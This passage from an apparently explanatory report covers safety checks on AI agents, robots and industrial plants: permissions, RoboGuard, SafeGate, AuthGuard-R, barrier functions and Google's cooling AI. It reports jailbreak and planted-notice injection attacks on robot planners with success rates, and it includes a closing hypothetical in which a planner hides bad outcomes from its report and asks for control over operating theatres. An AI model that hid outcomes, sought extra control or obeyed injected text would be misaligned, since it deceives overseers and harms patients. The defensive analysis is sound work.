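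MiniScope discards a session's permissions when the session ends, unless the user chose "Always allow". Within a session, it adds permissions but never removes them. After a few weeks, someone who clicks "Always allow" whenever the agent asks will have an agent with most of the authority that MiniScope was supposed to withhold. A second problem, which *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out, is that a call may be permitted even though the evidence that justified it has gone stale. Expiry dates on permissions help with both problems, but users then see more prompts.

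Permissions can also combine across agents, which is the subject of *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026). An agent that can read salaries and another that can email people outside the company could leak the salaries together if they can exchange messages, though neither could do so alone. Someone reviewing each agent's permissions separately would find nothing wrong.

### Budgets, and messages nobody can take back

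A budget suits actions whose damage grows with their number or size. Suppose the accounts agent may make 20 payments a day of at most €2,000 each. It can then lose at most €40,000 a day, or €120,000 if nobody notices for three days. The cap on single payments isn't enough alone, because a planner can split €18,400 into ten payments of €1,840. Capping the daily total at €10,000 reduces the three-day maximum to €30,000, but the agent will have to stop on days when genuine invoices exceed that total. These limits hold whether the loss comes from a mistake, an attack or a planner with its own aims, although the last two are more likely to use the whole budget.

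Budgets and delays are less useful for messages. One email can reveal a customer's medical history, and the company can't undo that disclosure, whereas it could change a leaked password. A ten-minute delay before sending helps only if someone checks the outgoing mail during that time.

A company whose AI agent sends email has to set limits before a message is sent. It can restrict the recipients, cap how many people one message reaches, and keep private records out of the step that writes the message. None of these limits rules out a customer-service agent emailing one customer another customer's details, because the agent needs to write to customers about their own records. The company can have a person approve each message, or accept that some will be wrong.

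## Robots and the checks between planner and motors

A physical movement, like a sent email, can't be taken back. A robot that drives into someone can't undo the collision, so the check has to come before or during the movement. Most robots turn a request into motion in stages, so there are several places to put a check.

### From request to motor

*AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes four layers in a robot run by a language model. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital robot to bring medicine from the pharmacy. A user interface takes the request, and the planner breaks it into steps. A translator turns each step into a command the robot supports, such as `goto(pharmacy)`. A low-level controller then converts the destination into wheel speeds many times a second. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) adds a feedback loop, in which sensors report the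 outcome to the planner so it can revise the plan.

The translator and controller together form the executor. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that things can go wrong at every layer. The request may be ambiguous, the planner may follow an injected instruction, the translator may turn a vague step into an overly powerful command, and the controller may carry out a valid command in a dangerous situation. Huang and colleagues give the example of "move forward", which is harmless in an open space but catastrophic near a cliff. A check therefore needs information about the surroundings as well as the command.

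The check also has to examine the commands, not what the model tells the user. Huang and colleagues describe attacks in which the model refuses a harmful request in words but still outputs the commands that carry it out.

Similar layers existed long before language models. In the *three-layer architectures* of the 1990s, a slow planner worked out what to do, a sequencer chose the next step and handled failures, and fast feedback loops ran the motors. NASA tested a related design in May 1999, when software called Remote Agent controlled the space probe Deep Space 1. Its planner turned goals into a schedule, an executive carried it out, and a diagnosis program compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft to find faults. During the first run, a timing bug in the executive prevented it from switching off the engine as planned, and the ground team stopped the experiment. Checking the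 plan alone would not have caught this bug. A second run a few days later went well.

### RoboGuard

The inspection robot in the opening section rejects destinations it can't reach, but it will drive to a reachable emergency exit and block it. RoboGuard, a mediator from the guardrail study by Ravichandran and colleagues, adds rules about harm, which the operator writes in ordinary language. The rules in the main tests were to respect privacy, not harm people, and avoid hazardous areas.

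Software can't compare a rule like "don't harm people" with a command like `goto(region_7)`. RoboGuard therefore uses a second language model to make the rules specific. This model receives the rules, the robot's list of commands and its current map of regions, objects and the connections between them. It never receives the user's prompt, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner doesn't reach it.

The second model works through each rule step by step and writes constraints in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for what must or must not happen over a sequence of steps. `G` means always, `F` means eventually, `X` means at the next step, and `!` means not.

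Take a map with two regions and a robot whose only command is `goto`. There are two possible actions, `goto(region_1)` and `goto(region_2)`. If the map shows that region 2 is a construction site, the model can forbid it with

`G(!goto(region_2))`.

Ordinary software then turns the constraints into an *automaton*, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads the plan. This constraint needs only two states, "safe" and "violated". The automaton starts in "safe" and stays there when it reads `goto(region_1)`. If it reads `goto(region_2)`, it moves to "violated" and stays there for the rest of the plan. A plan passes if the automaton finishes in "safe".

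| Plan | States of the automaton | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Go to region 1 | safe, safe | Passes |
| Go to region 1, then region 2 | safe, safe, violated | Fails |
| Go to region 2, then region 1 | safe, violated, violated | Fails |

When a plan fails the safety check, RoboGuard returns the safety constraints instead of the plan. In this example, the robot could satisfy them by staying where it is. Ravichandran and colleagues describe the method as following the planner's proposal as far as possible, but their algorithm accepts or discards the plan as a whole, so a single forbidden step causes the permitted steps to be discarded too.

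Temporal logic can also express rules about order. For example, `G(goto(exit) -> F(!goto(exit)))` requires a robot that goes to the exit to go somewhere else later. A second rule, `G(goto(ward) -> X(!goto(kitchen)))`, would prevent the robot from going directly from an isolation ward to the kitchen. Checking each command separately can't catch that trip.

### How well RoboGuard worked

The tests used GPT-4o for both the planner and the second model. Ravichandran and colleagues chose seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, looking for a weapon and colliding with a person, and wrote ten prompts for each. They ran every prompt in three kinds of simulated surroundings, which gave 210 trials per attack.

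| Attack | Succeeds without RoboGuard | Succeeds with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed template that presents the task as a film scene | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared against the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, adapted to RoboGuard's decisions | – | 2.5% |
| RoboPAIR, with access to the map and constraints too | – | 5.2% |

On a real wheeled robot, RoboPAIR made the planner comply with all 35 harmful prompts, and RoboGuard stopped every one. In one trial, the attacker wanted the robot to hit a person, but nobody was on the map yet, so RoboGuard let the robot explore. When a person appeared on the map, the second model wrote a new constraint that kept the robot away.

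The planner completed all of its safe tasks with and without RoboGuard. This is weak evidence that the check does not interfere with safe tasks, because each setting had only ten of them and most were simple, such as inspecting a plant or counting chairs.

In a test set in an office building, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the second model reasoned step by step and 12.8% of the time when it had to write its constraints immediately. Each check took one model call and about 4,300 tokens. This is much less computation than the attacks required, but a check is still far too slow for decisions about wheel speed.

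### What the safety theorem covers

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard's final output satisfies the safety constraints, whatever the planner proposes. The proof covers the part that compares plans with constraints, but it can't cover the part that writes the constraints, because a language model does that.

If the second model fails to identify a hammer as a possible weapon, it writes no constraint about the hammer, and the automaton correctly passes a plan to find the hammer for an attacker. Ravichandran and colleagues trace RoboGuard's failures to such missing or unsuitable constraints. The map can cause the same problem. If the robot's camera misses a person, the second model can't write a constraint to protect them.

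RoboGuard therefore still relies on a model's judgement, but it does so more safely, because the second model does not converse with the user and outputs a short list of constraints that an engineer can read. An attacker would have to influence this model through the map, for example by changing what the robot's camera sees.

The tests show how RoboGuard handles a planner that a malicious user has manipulated. RoboGuard applies the same constraints to a planner's honest mistakes, but a planner and a checker that both run on GPT-4o may share blind spots. A planner with aims of its own could also influence the check, because it chooses which regions to map and which objects to inspect, and so partly determines what information the checker has.

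### SafeGate's contracts

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) object that fixed constraints catch only what an engineer thought to check. Their system, SafeGate, examines the request before the planner writes anything and can ask a question instead of guessing.

One of their sample requests is to bring hot coffee to the user's daughter. A language model lists the hazards, taking into account the action, the room and the person. It also lists missing information that matters, such as the daughter's age. SafeGate then tries to match each hazard to a template that a person has written, with conditions for preventing the harm. Fixed rules make the decision:

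- If a severe hazard can't be prevented, SafeGate rejects the request.
- If important information is missing, it asks the user.
- If a hazard has no template, it waits for someone to write one.
- Otherwise it authorises the task.

For an authorised task, SafeGate combines the conditions from the templates into a *task safety contract*. The contract has three parts, and for the coffee they might look like this:

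- An *invariant* must hold throughout the task. The cup must stay upright.
- A *guard* must hold before a particular action. Before the robot hands over the cup, the recipient must be sitting down.
- An *abort condition* stops the task immediately. The robot must stop if a small child comes within half a metre.

Before the robot moves, software predicts the situation after each step of the plan, including where the robot would be and which objects would be hot. If any condition in the contract fails, the planner gets a limited number of attempts to repair the plan. A monitor then checks the contract again before and after every real action. Once the monitor has stopped the robot, it blocks all further actions, so the planner can't continue after a violation.

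Stopping can also cause harm. A drone that switches off its rotors falls, and a robot that freezes in a doorway blocks the way out. An abort condition is only useful if the machine has a safe way to stop. Industrial plants handle this problem with fallback controllers.

Obi and colleagues compared the first part of SafeGate, up to the decision, with other systems on 230 requests. All the systems in the table ran on GPT-4o.

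| System | Safe requests authorised | Unsafe requests authorised | Ambiguous requests answered with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o with instructions only | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Can't ask |

RoboGuard's 39% is far worse than the 2.3% in its own tests, but the two figures measure different things. Ravichandran and colleagues set three rules for a robot that drives and looks around, then tested whether a jailbroken planner could make it break them. Many of the dangers in the newer test come from what the request leaves out, such as what is in a bottle the robot is asked to bring from the fridge. Obi and colleagues produced both the benchmark and SafeGate's first templates, which may have helped SafeGate.

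SafeGate is weak at handling ambiguous requests, as the last column shows. It asked a question in response to fewer than a third of them, although that was the right response to all of them.

In a further test with 30 simulated scenarios, all involving hazardous tasks, SafeGate blocked every task and RoboGuard authorised 28. A system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's score. None of these numbers measures the contracts, which Obi and colleagues tried on a real robot but describe only in general terms. The contracts are a sensible way to keep checking after approval, but there is little evidence yet of how many accidents they prevent.

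### Safe routes to the wrong place

Chepuri and Srivastava describe a hospital robot that has to deliver a package of medicine to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a notice saying the station is closed and packages should go to Station 103. The planner treats the notice as a new order and plans a route to Station 103. The route is free of obstacles and hazards, so a safety check may well pass it. But nobody with the authority to change the destination has done so, and the patient at Station 101 doesn't get the medicine.

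AuthGuard-R adds a check on whether an action belongs to the mission. Before the robot starts, the operator confirms and signs a mission that lists the robot, the permitted actions, objects and places, any limits on speed or force, and an expiry time. The digital signature makes later changes detectable. Software compares every command with the signed mission, and the robot acts only if the command matches the mission and passes a separate safety check.

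The planner may use the notice as information, for example to suggest asking for help. It can't use the notice to change the destination, because text from the camera has no authority over that part of the mission. If Station 101 really is closed, the operator has to sign a new mission.

In 240 attempts to divert two language models, the planner proposed an unauthorised action 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109. This mostly shows that the software works as designed, because an attempt counted toward the 109 only if the planner changed a protected part of the mission, and AuthGuard-R works by comparing those parts. The result is little evidence of how hard the attacks were to stop.

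The planners' compliance rates are more informative. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the planted change in 23 of 120 attempts, compared with 86 of 120 for the small open model Qwen2.5 7B. Claude resisted most kinds of attack, but it switched to the wrong object in all ten trials of a fixed text designed to cause that error. A planner that usually resists attacks can therefore still have a specific weakness that an attacker can exploit reliably.

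The tests covered planners and software, without a robot or simulator. In a separate set of hand-written cases, AuthGuard-R allowed all seven legitimate actions. Seven is too few to show how often it would wrongly block actions in a busy hospital, where destinations change for good reasons.

Chepuri and Srivastava assume that the planner may be completely hostile, so the protection doesn't depend on why the planner proposes a bad action. The protection covers only what the mission specifies. A robot with permission to carry the right package to the right station may still carry it carelessly. If the operator signs a mission with the wrong room, the software enforces the wrong room. If the robot's location software mistakes Station 103 for Station 101, a delivery to 103 looks authorised. An attacker could also put up false notices to make the robot keep stopping for instructions.

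Signing each mission takes less work than approving each command. Claude Code users rejected whole plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that people may give a mission more thought. But a language model may draft the mission, so the operator has to read it closely enough to notice a wrong package number.

### Control barrier functions

A step such as `goto(nurse_station)` can take a minute, and people may walk in front of the robot several times during it. A *control barrier function* checks the motor commands rather than the step itself. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains the theory.

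An engineer first describes the machine by its *state* *x*, such as its position and speed. The engineer then chooses a function *h*(*x*) that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. All states with *h*(*x*) ≥ 0 make up the *safe set*. A motor command *u* is acceptable if

ḣ(*x*, *u*) ≥ −α(*h*(*x*)),

where ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

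When the machine is well inside the safe set, the condition lets *h* fall quickly. This limit tightens as *h* approaches zero, and at zero *h* cannot fall at all. Under some technical assumptions, a machine that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition never leaves it.

Suppose a delivery robot is driving towards a wall at speed *v* and can brake at up to *b*. It needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. If the wall is *d* metres away, a good choice is

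*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*),

the space that would be left after an emergency stop. At 2 metres per second with brakes that can manage 2 m/s², the robot needs 1 metre to stop. With the simple choice α(*h*) = *h*, the condition limits the robot's acceleration to *b*(*h*/*v* − 1). A negative limit means that it has to brake.

| Distance to the wall | Space left after an emergency stop (*h*) | Highest acceleration allowed |
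|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 m/s² (may keep its speed) |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² (must brake) |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (must brake fully) |

A filter between the controller and the motors applies the condition. It passes an acceptable command unchanged and replaces any other with the closest acceptable one. If the robot is 2 metres from the wall and the controller commands a constant speed, the filter brakes at 1 m/s² instead. Finding the closest acceptable command is an optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) reports that controllers based on the same kind of problem have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a human-sized walking robot and on model cars.

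This filter comes closer to Anderson's reference monitor than a language model can, because it is small enough to analyse and can check every motor command. It also works the same way whether the planner has made a mistake, is following an attacker's instructions or is pursuing its own goal of hitting the wall.

The guarantee depends on the engineer's description of the machine. If a wet floor halves the braking power, the robot needs 2 metres to stop from this speed, but the filter still treats 1.5 metres as safe. If a person steps out 80 centimetres in front of the robot, the robot is immediately outside the safe set, and even full braking can't stop it in time.

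Sometimes no command satisfies every requirement. A robot with a wall ahead and a forklift close behind may have to slow down for one and speed up for the other. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* that conflicts between safety requirements and the limits of the motors can leave a filter without a solution. For machines whose motion follows linear equations, they give tests that can show in advance where a solution will always exist.

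### Connecting the motor filter to the plan

A barrier function enforces only the constraints its engineer has written into *h*. The one above keeps the robot away from the wall but does not cover medicine or privacy. *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics* (Khan, Andrev and colleagues, 2025) describes SAFER, a system that tries to connect the two levels. One language model plans, a second reviews the plan for safety, and a program translates the resulting constraints into barrier functions. Other barrier functions keep the robot's joints and motors within the manufacturer's limits.

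This lets the filter enforce task-specific requirements, such as keeping a robot arm out of an area where a person is working. But the filter can't enforce a constraint that the language models leave out, so SAFER's guarantee has the same gap as RoboGuard's.

Some mistakes never put a robot in an unsafe position. Khan and colleagues mention a plan in which an arm picks something up but never puts it down. Every movement in that plan could satisfy the barrier functions. In their tests on tasks for one to three robots, a judge model scored the finished plans. It still found an average of about 17 to 20 safety violations per task when SAFER used GPT-4o, and about 6 to 13 with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. These counts are a language model's judgements of written plans, not accidents, but they suggest that a second model's criticism leaves many problems for later checks to catch.

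### Models that output movements

RoboGuard and AuthGuard-R both need named commands. A *vision-language-action model* turns images and an instruction directly into movements, and it doesn't have to produce such commands. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, represents small movements of a robot arm as if they were words. π0, which Physical Intelligence introduced in 2024, can output commands for a robot's joints up to 50 times a second.

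Ravichandran and colleagues call this line of work preliminary and see a sizeable gap between what such models can do and what consumer products need. A journal accepted their paper in February 2026, and such assessments can quickly become outdated. Their assessment is also about usefulness, and a model that isn't good enough for a product can still injure someone in a laboratory.

Some 2025 designs restore a layer between the request and the movements. In Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, one model reasons about the task and gives instructions in ordinary language to a second model, which moves the robot. Helix, from the robot maker Figure, combines a slower model with a faster one, but they communicate through a list of numbers that doesn't translate directly into words. Both designs separate planning from movement, but only Gemini Robotics 1.5 gives a mediator a sentence to check,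 and the model that moves the robot might still do something other than what the sentence describes.

Which of the checks in this section would still work on a robot without a readable plan depends on the information each one needs.

| Check | What it needs | Without a readable plan |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate's decision on the request | The request and a description of the scene | Still works |
| RoboGuard's automaton | Named actions and places | Has nothing to compare |
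| AuthGuard-R's mission check | The action, object, place and limits | Could still limit area, speed and time |
| Barrier function | Position, speed and a model of the machine | Still works |

The case in the third row is possible because engineers can express some mission limits as barrier functions. If *h* is the robot's distance from the edge of its permitted area, the motor filter keeps the robot out of Station 103 without using the plan. But a function of position and speed cannot distinguish one package of medicine from another.

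A separate model could watch the robot's camera feed and try to identify what the robot is doing. This model would make mistakes, and it could recognise many actions only after they had begun. That might be soon enough when the robot is carrying a box slowly, but not when it is pouring a liquid.

For the most serious actions, a hospital could take the decision away from the model that moves the arm. It could keep medicines in a cabinet with electronic locks and have ordinary software open a drawer only if the signed mission names the package inside. The robot would then directly control its arm, within the limits of the motor filter, but not the lock.

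## Bounded direct control of industrial plants

Most equipment in an industrial plant takes its commands from ordinary software. An AI planner for such a plant usually chooses *setpoints*, the target values that the existing controllers then try to reach. Similarly, a person sets a thermostat to 20 degrees and leaves it to control the boiler. Google first let an AI system recommend setpoints for its data centres and later let it apply them.

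### From advice to automatic control

Pumps, chillers and cooling towers remove the heat produced by a data centre's computers. Finding the most efficient settings for this equipment is hard because even ten machines with ten settings each have 10 billion possible combinations, and the best one changes with the weather and the computers' workload.

*DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that Google built with its AI laboratory DeepMind. The developers trained neural networks on past sensor readings to predict a data center's *power usage effectiveness* (PUE), the energy used by the whole building divided by the energy used by its computers. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to make sure a recommendation wouldn't push the data center outside its limits.

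Human experts reviewed the recommendations and entered them by hand. Jim Gao, who had helped design the cooling plant, describes the first trials in Sequoia Capital's *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, a podcast interview. Some recommendations looked so odd that he and the operators thought the AI had learned the wrong thing. They tried the settings anyway, and energy use fell. The experts could have refused, but they couldn't tell a good setting from a bad one by looking at it. Trying the odd ones was reasonable because they were on site and could presumably change them back.

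The operators themselves asked for the system to apply its own settings. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the operators had learned useful practices from the system's advice, such as spreading the load over more machines, but that carrying it out took too much effort and supervision. According to an interview with Gao, they were tired of checking their email about every 15 minutes. By August 2018 the system was applying its own settings in several data centres, which is the change from tool mode to agent mode that Karnofsky described.

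### The five-minute cycle

The 2018 system goes through the same steps every five minutes, or 288 times a day:

1. It sends a snapshot of readings from thousands of sensors to the cloud.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The system discards combinations that break the operators' safety limits or whose effects it can't predict with confidence, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
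4. The data centre's local control system checks the chosen settings against its own limits before applying them.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, explain how a closely related system handles uncertainty. Ten networks make the same prediction, and the system measures how far they disagree. If μ is their average prediction for a sensor reading, σ the standard deviation of their predictions and *u* the upper limit, a setting stays in consideration only if

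μ + σ ≤ *u*.

Suppose the water leaving the plant must not be warmer than 45°F. For one setting, the networks predict an average of 44.5°F, with a standard deviation of 0.3°F. The sum is 44.8°F, so the system keeps this setting. For another, the average is lower, at 44.2°F, but the networks disagree more, with a standard deviation of 1.0°F. The sum is 45.2°F, so the system discards that setting.

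In about one in 20 decisions, this related system favours a setting for which the networks' predictions of energy use differ, because the result will provide more information. It had to learn on real buildings because its developers had no accurate simulator. Its experiments had to stay within the same limits as its other choices.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms for Google's data centres. Besides the uncertainty estimates and the double check in steps 3 and 4, software continuously monitors the plant for violations. If the AI breaks a limit, control passes automatically to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid sudden changes. The cloud and the plant stay in constant communication. Fixed rules can take over the cooling from the AI, and a human operator can override the AI at any time.

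The double check catches more errors if the local limits come from different people or different reasoning than the cloud limits, and fewer if both checks rely on the same faulty sensor. In one of the buildings that Luo and colleagues studied, a chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe. The AI learned to request 47°F from the chiller so that the supply thermometer would read 45°F, the limit for that pipe. This was sensible if the supply thermometer was right. If the supply thermometer was the faulty one, the water would have been too warm, and any check that used that thermometer would have missed the problem.

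### What the savings figures measure

Google reported that automatic control reduced the electrical power needed for each ton of cooling by 12% at launch and by about 30% after nine months. A ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removed. A site that had needed 1 kilowatt per ton before would have needed 0.88 at launch and about 0.70 nine months later.

Gamble and Gao write that they purposely kept Google's system within a narrower operating range than it might have used, giving up some energy savings for safety and reliability. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

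The advisory system of 2016 had reportedly cut cooling energy by 40%, ten percentage points more than the direct-control system. The two figures come from different kinds of comparison, so the gap can't be attributed to the narrower range.

| System | Reported saving | Measure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, advice (2016) | 40% | Energy used for cooling | A live site with the recommendations switched off |
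| Google, automatic control (2018) | 12%, rising to about 30% | Power per ton of cooling | Past performance before AI control |
| University chiller plant (2022 paper) | 9% | Energy used by the chiller plant | Fixed rules on alternate days |
| Mixed-use building (2022 paper) | 13% | Energy used by the chiller plant | Fixed rules on alternate days |

The 2016 test switched the recommendations on and off, whereas the 2018 figure is a trailing twelve-month average compared with earlier performance. Operators had also learned from the advisory system by then. If the historical baseline includes months when they applied those lessons, there was less left to save. Nobody has published a comparison of narrow and wide limits on the same plant, which would be needed to measure how much energy saving the safety margin gives up.

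The rise from 12% to 30% is also hard to interpret. Google attributes it to the growing amount of training data, but a comparison with the past can't separate the effect of more data from that of changes in software or equipment. Luo and colleagues saw savings grow during one of their experiments and suggest more data, software fixes and more favourable weather as possible reasons.

There is less evidence about safety than about energy. Gamble and Gao call the system safe and dependable, but they don't say how often the local controller refused an action or how often the fallback took over.

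### Later systems

The two buildings in the last rows of the table belonged to customers of Trane Technologies, a maker of building controls. Luo and colleagues, from DeepMind, Google and Trane, alternated daily between the AI and Trane's fixed rules for three months at each site. They compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand, and left out the two hours after each handover. This design gives much better evidence than a comparison with past years. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still counts the work as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting deployment.

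Much of the work was writing down the limits. The AI had to respect 59 constraints on its settings and 24 on future sensor readings. Software can guarantee the first kind by never proposing a forbidden setting, but meeting the second kind depends on predictions that may be wrong. The building managers could easily recognise bad situations but had never had to list them all in advance. Some of their constraints contradicted each other, at times leaving no permitted setting.

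Trane's rules had chosen the same settings so consistently that the early networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the building's demand, often ignoring the settings. An ordinary accuracy test would have missed this problem because the predictions were good, but they were useless for choosing a setting. The engineers found the problem by changing one setting at a time, for example from two chillers to one, and checking whether the prediction changed as an expert would expect.

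Gao left Google's project to co-found Phaidra, which has sold AI control of industrial plants since it started in 2019, according to Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise*. In a March press release, Phaidra (2026) announced that the cloud company CoreWeave would extend Phaidra's agents across its liquid-cooled data centres. The present status of Google's own system is unclear. Google reports an average PUE of 1.09 for all its data centres in 2025, but an average can't show how much of that efficiency, if any, comes from AI control.

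### Was it direct control?

By the test in the opening section, the 2018 system had an automatic check, the third of the five grades, because Google's local control system could reject any action. It was therefore not direct control, although Gamble and Gao say that the system was "directly controlling" the cooling.

| | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the settings | The AI recommends, experts decide | The AI |
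| Who applies them | Experts, by hand | Software |
| What can refuse a setting before it takes effect | The experts | The local control system |
| Who sets the operating limits | Engineers and operators | Operators |
| What runs the plant without the AI | Fixed rules | Fixed rules |
| Grade | 1, advice | 3, automatic check |

The system skipped the second grade, in which operators approve each recommendation. Approval would have saved them some typing, but they would still have had to look at every one. An operator can end AI control at any time, but this override doesn't put the system in grade 2, because each new setting takes effect without anyone's approval.

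There is a case for grade 4, bounded direct control, because Gamble and Gao don't list the local limits. If the local system only checks that each number is within a fixed range, the AI can choose any value in that range. A local system that also considers the state of the plant, such as whether a chiller has just been switched off, checks the action itself. Trane's installation clearly had the second kind, because the building's management system checked whether each action was safe and could change it before passing it on.

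Inside the limits, the two grades differ little. A permitted setting that wastes energy takes effect under either grade and stays in place until the next decision, up to five minutes later.

### When stopping is dangerous

Nothing happens if a mediator refuses an email, but if it refuses a new cooling setting, the old one stays in force and may soon be wrong as the weather and the servers' workload change. Switching the cooling equipment off would be worse, because the servers would overheat. Such a plant therefore needs a *safe state* in which the equipment keeps running, and some mechanism to keep it in that state.

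A *fallback controller* runs the plant when the AI does not. It is usually simpler and less efficient than the AI, but people understand it and have used it for years. In the Trane buildings, the fixed rules ran the plant by default, and the AI took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control went back to the rules automatically if the AI exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to find any permitted setting. Either company could also switch the AI off by hand if that company disliked its recommendations. Trane then had to flip the switch again to restart the AI.

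A fallback controller must be able to take over from any state in which the AI leaves the plant. If the AI has let the water get as warm as the equipment can tolerate, a rule-based fallback may not be able to cool it in time. Google's narrower operating range probably helps because it keeps the plant closer to the conditions the rules were written for. The fallback also has to work when the cloud connection fails, so it should run on site.

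The fallback can also deteriorate from lack of use. Equipment ages, sensors drift, and rules that nobody has run for two years may no longer suit the plant. The daily alternation in the Trane experiments also tested the fallback every second day. Even then, the fixed rules sometimes violated the limits the engineers had set for the AI, partly because some of those limits were too tight.

Delay can do as much harm as a wrong command. According to Phaidra's press release, thousands of AI chips can go from idle to full power within seconds, but an ordinary controller responds only after a sensor registers warmer coolant. That takes three to five minutes, by which time the chips may have to slow down to avoid overheating. Phaidra's agent monitors the chips' power supply instead and reacts in under ten seconds. The company says this reduced temperature overshoots by 75% to 80%, but these are its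 own figures, published to promote its product.

A person who checks email every 15 minutes can't approve such commands, and a slow automatic reviewer would bring back the delay that the agent removes, so mediators in such a plant have to be simple programs that run on site. A monitor that watches only the coolant may not detect a bad command for several minutes. The chips' ability to slow themselves down is therefore valuable, because it limits the damage without depending on the agent, its mediator or the coolant sensor.

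### The December 2025 guidance

Engineers call the systems that monitor and run physical processes *operational technology* (OT). The main official advice on using AI in OT is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven other agencies from the US, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK.

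The guidance is clearest about language models, which it says "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because AI can invent plausible but false information. "Safety" here means the physical safety of people and property. According to the guidance, predictive models, like those in Google's system, typically belong in the layers that run the plant, while language models typically work in the business layers above, perhaps on data exported from the plant.

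The sentence allows a language model to propose a maintenance schedule if something else determines whether the schedule is safe. Google's arrangement would also meet this requirement, because its networks aren't language models and people set the limits that determine what is safe.

The guidance states that "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", and adds that people build the tools that put oversight into practice, so it doesn't require someone to approve every setting. But it does tell operators to "Limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop", citing safety and latency. Where AI directly influences control, problems can grow before anyone notices them, so the agencies suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person should step in.

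How far Google's system would satisfy that advice is debatable. Its operators supervise the plant and can take over, but no person is involved in a normal five-minute cycle. The word "limit" can also be read in several ways. Latency can be a reason for or against giving an AI direct control, since an AI in the cloud may be too slow for some processes, while a person is too slow to control the cooling of AI chips. For that cooling, people can exercise their responsibility only beforehand, by choosing the limits and testing the fallback.

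The advice on failsafes is more concrete. An AI system should be able to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations", and every process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should set the thresholds for reverting. They should also update their existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and to explain how to bypass or replace it.

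Manual control requires people who still know how to run the plant. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely on AI may lose that skill, and recommend training them to check its output with other instruments or their own senses. Such checks would help with the faulty thermometer, which no check based on its reading could catch.

To keep attackers out, the agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent way back in. This suits a system that gives advice, but it is hard to combine with automatic control from the cloud. A system like Google's needs a return path for its commands, and an attacker who gained control of that path could send commands too. The local check is then needed against attackers as well as the AI's mistakes. An attacker who can falsify the sensor readings may not need the return path, since false readings would lead the AI to choose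 bad settings and the local check might use the same readings.

### Guidance since then

The 2025 document is voluntary. It notes that international technical standards for AI mostly concern office computing, not physical plants, and that AI systems may not meet the safety certifications plants require.

On 1 May 2026 CISA and five partners published further guidance, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to CISA's summary (CISA, 2026), it advises organisations to limit agents' autonomy by denying them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data and critical systems. It also recommends strong identity management, continuous monitoring and several layers of defence. It focuses more on agents and their permissions than the 2025 document did, and its approach is close to the principle of least privilege. But it covers agents in all kinds of organisations rather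 than industrial plants specifically. Restricting permissions can keep an agent from opening the wrong valve, but it doesn't determine what should run the plant after the agent has been cut off.

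## Planners that can do harm through the plan itself

Google's 2016 advisory cooling system wasn't connected to the pumps and chillers, but in practice its recommendations determined how they ran, because the experts who entered them couldn't judge them in advance.

The argument for keeping planners away from actuators relies on the true premise that a bad plan does harm only when something carries it out. But people and programs carry out plans every day, and when they do, they act as the planner's actuators. Karnofsky's tool mode, in which a program reports its best action instead of executing it, therefore protects people only if they would notice a bad plan and refuse it.

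Suppose a hospital manager asks a planner that has no tools how to shorten the waiting list for surgery. The answer could do harm in at least three ways:

- The plan sends complicated cases back to their family doctors for more tests, which takes them off the list. The manager doesn't realise that some of these patients will get much sicker.
- The planner has predicted what will happen to these patients, but its report leaves this out because managers accept more plans that way.
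- The plan recommends letting the planner book the operating theatres itself, since software can fill a cancelled slot within seconds.

An ordinary search for high-scoring plans can produce plans that leave out bad news or ask for more control, so neither is necessarily a sign that the planner has its own aims.

### Consequences the reviewer can't see

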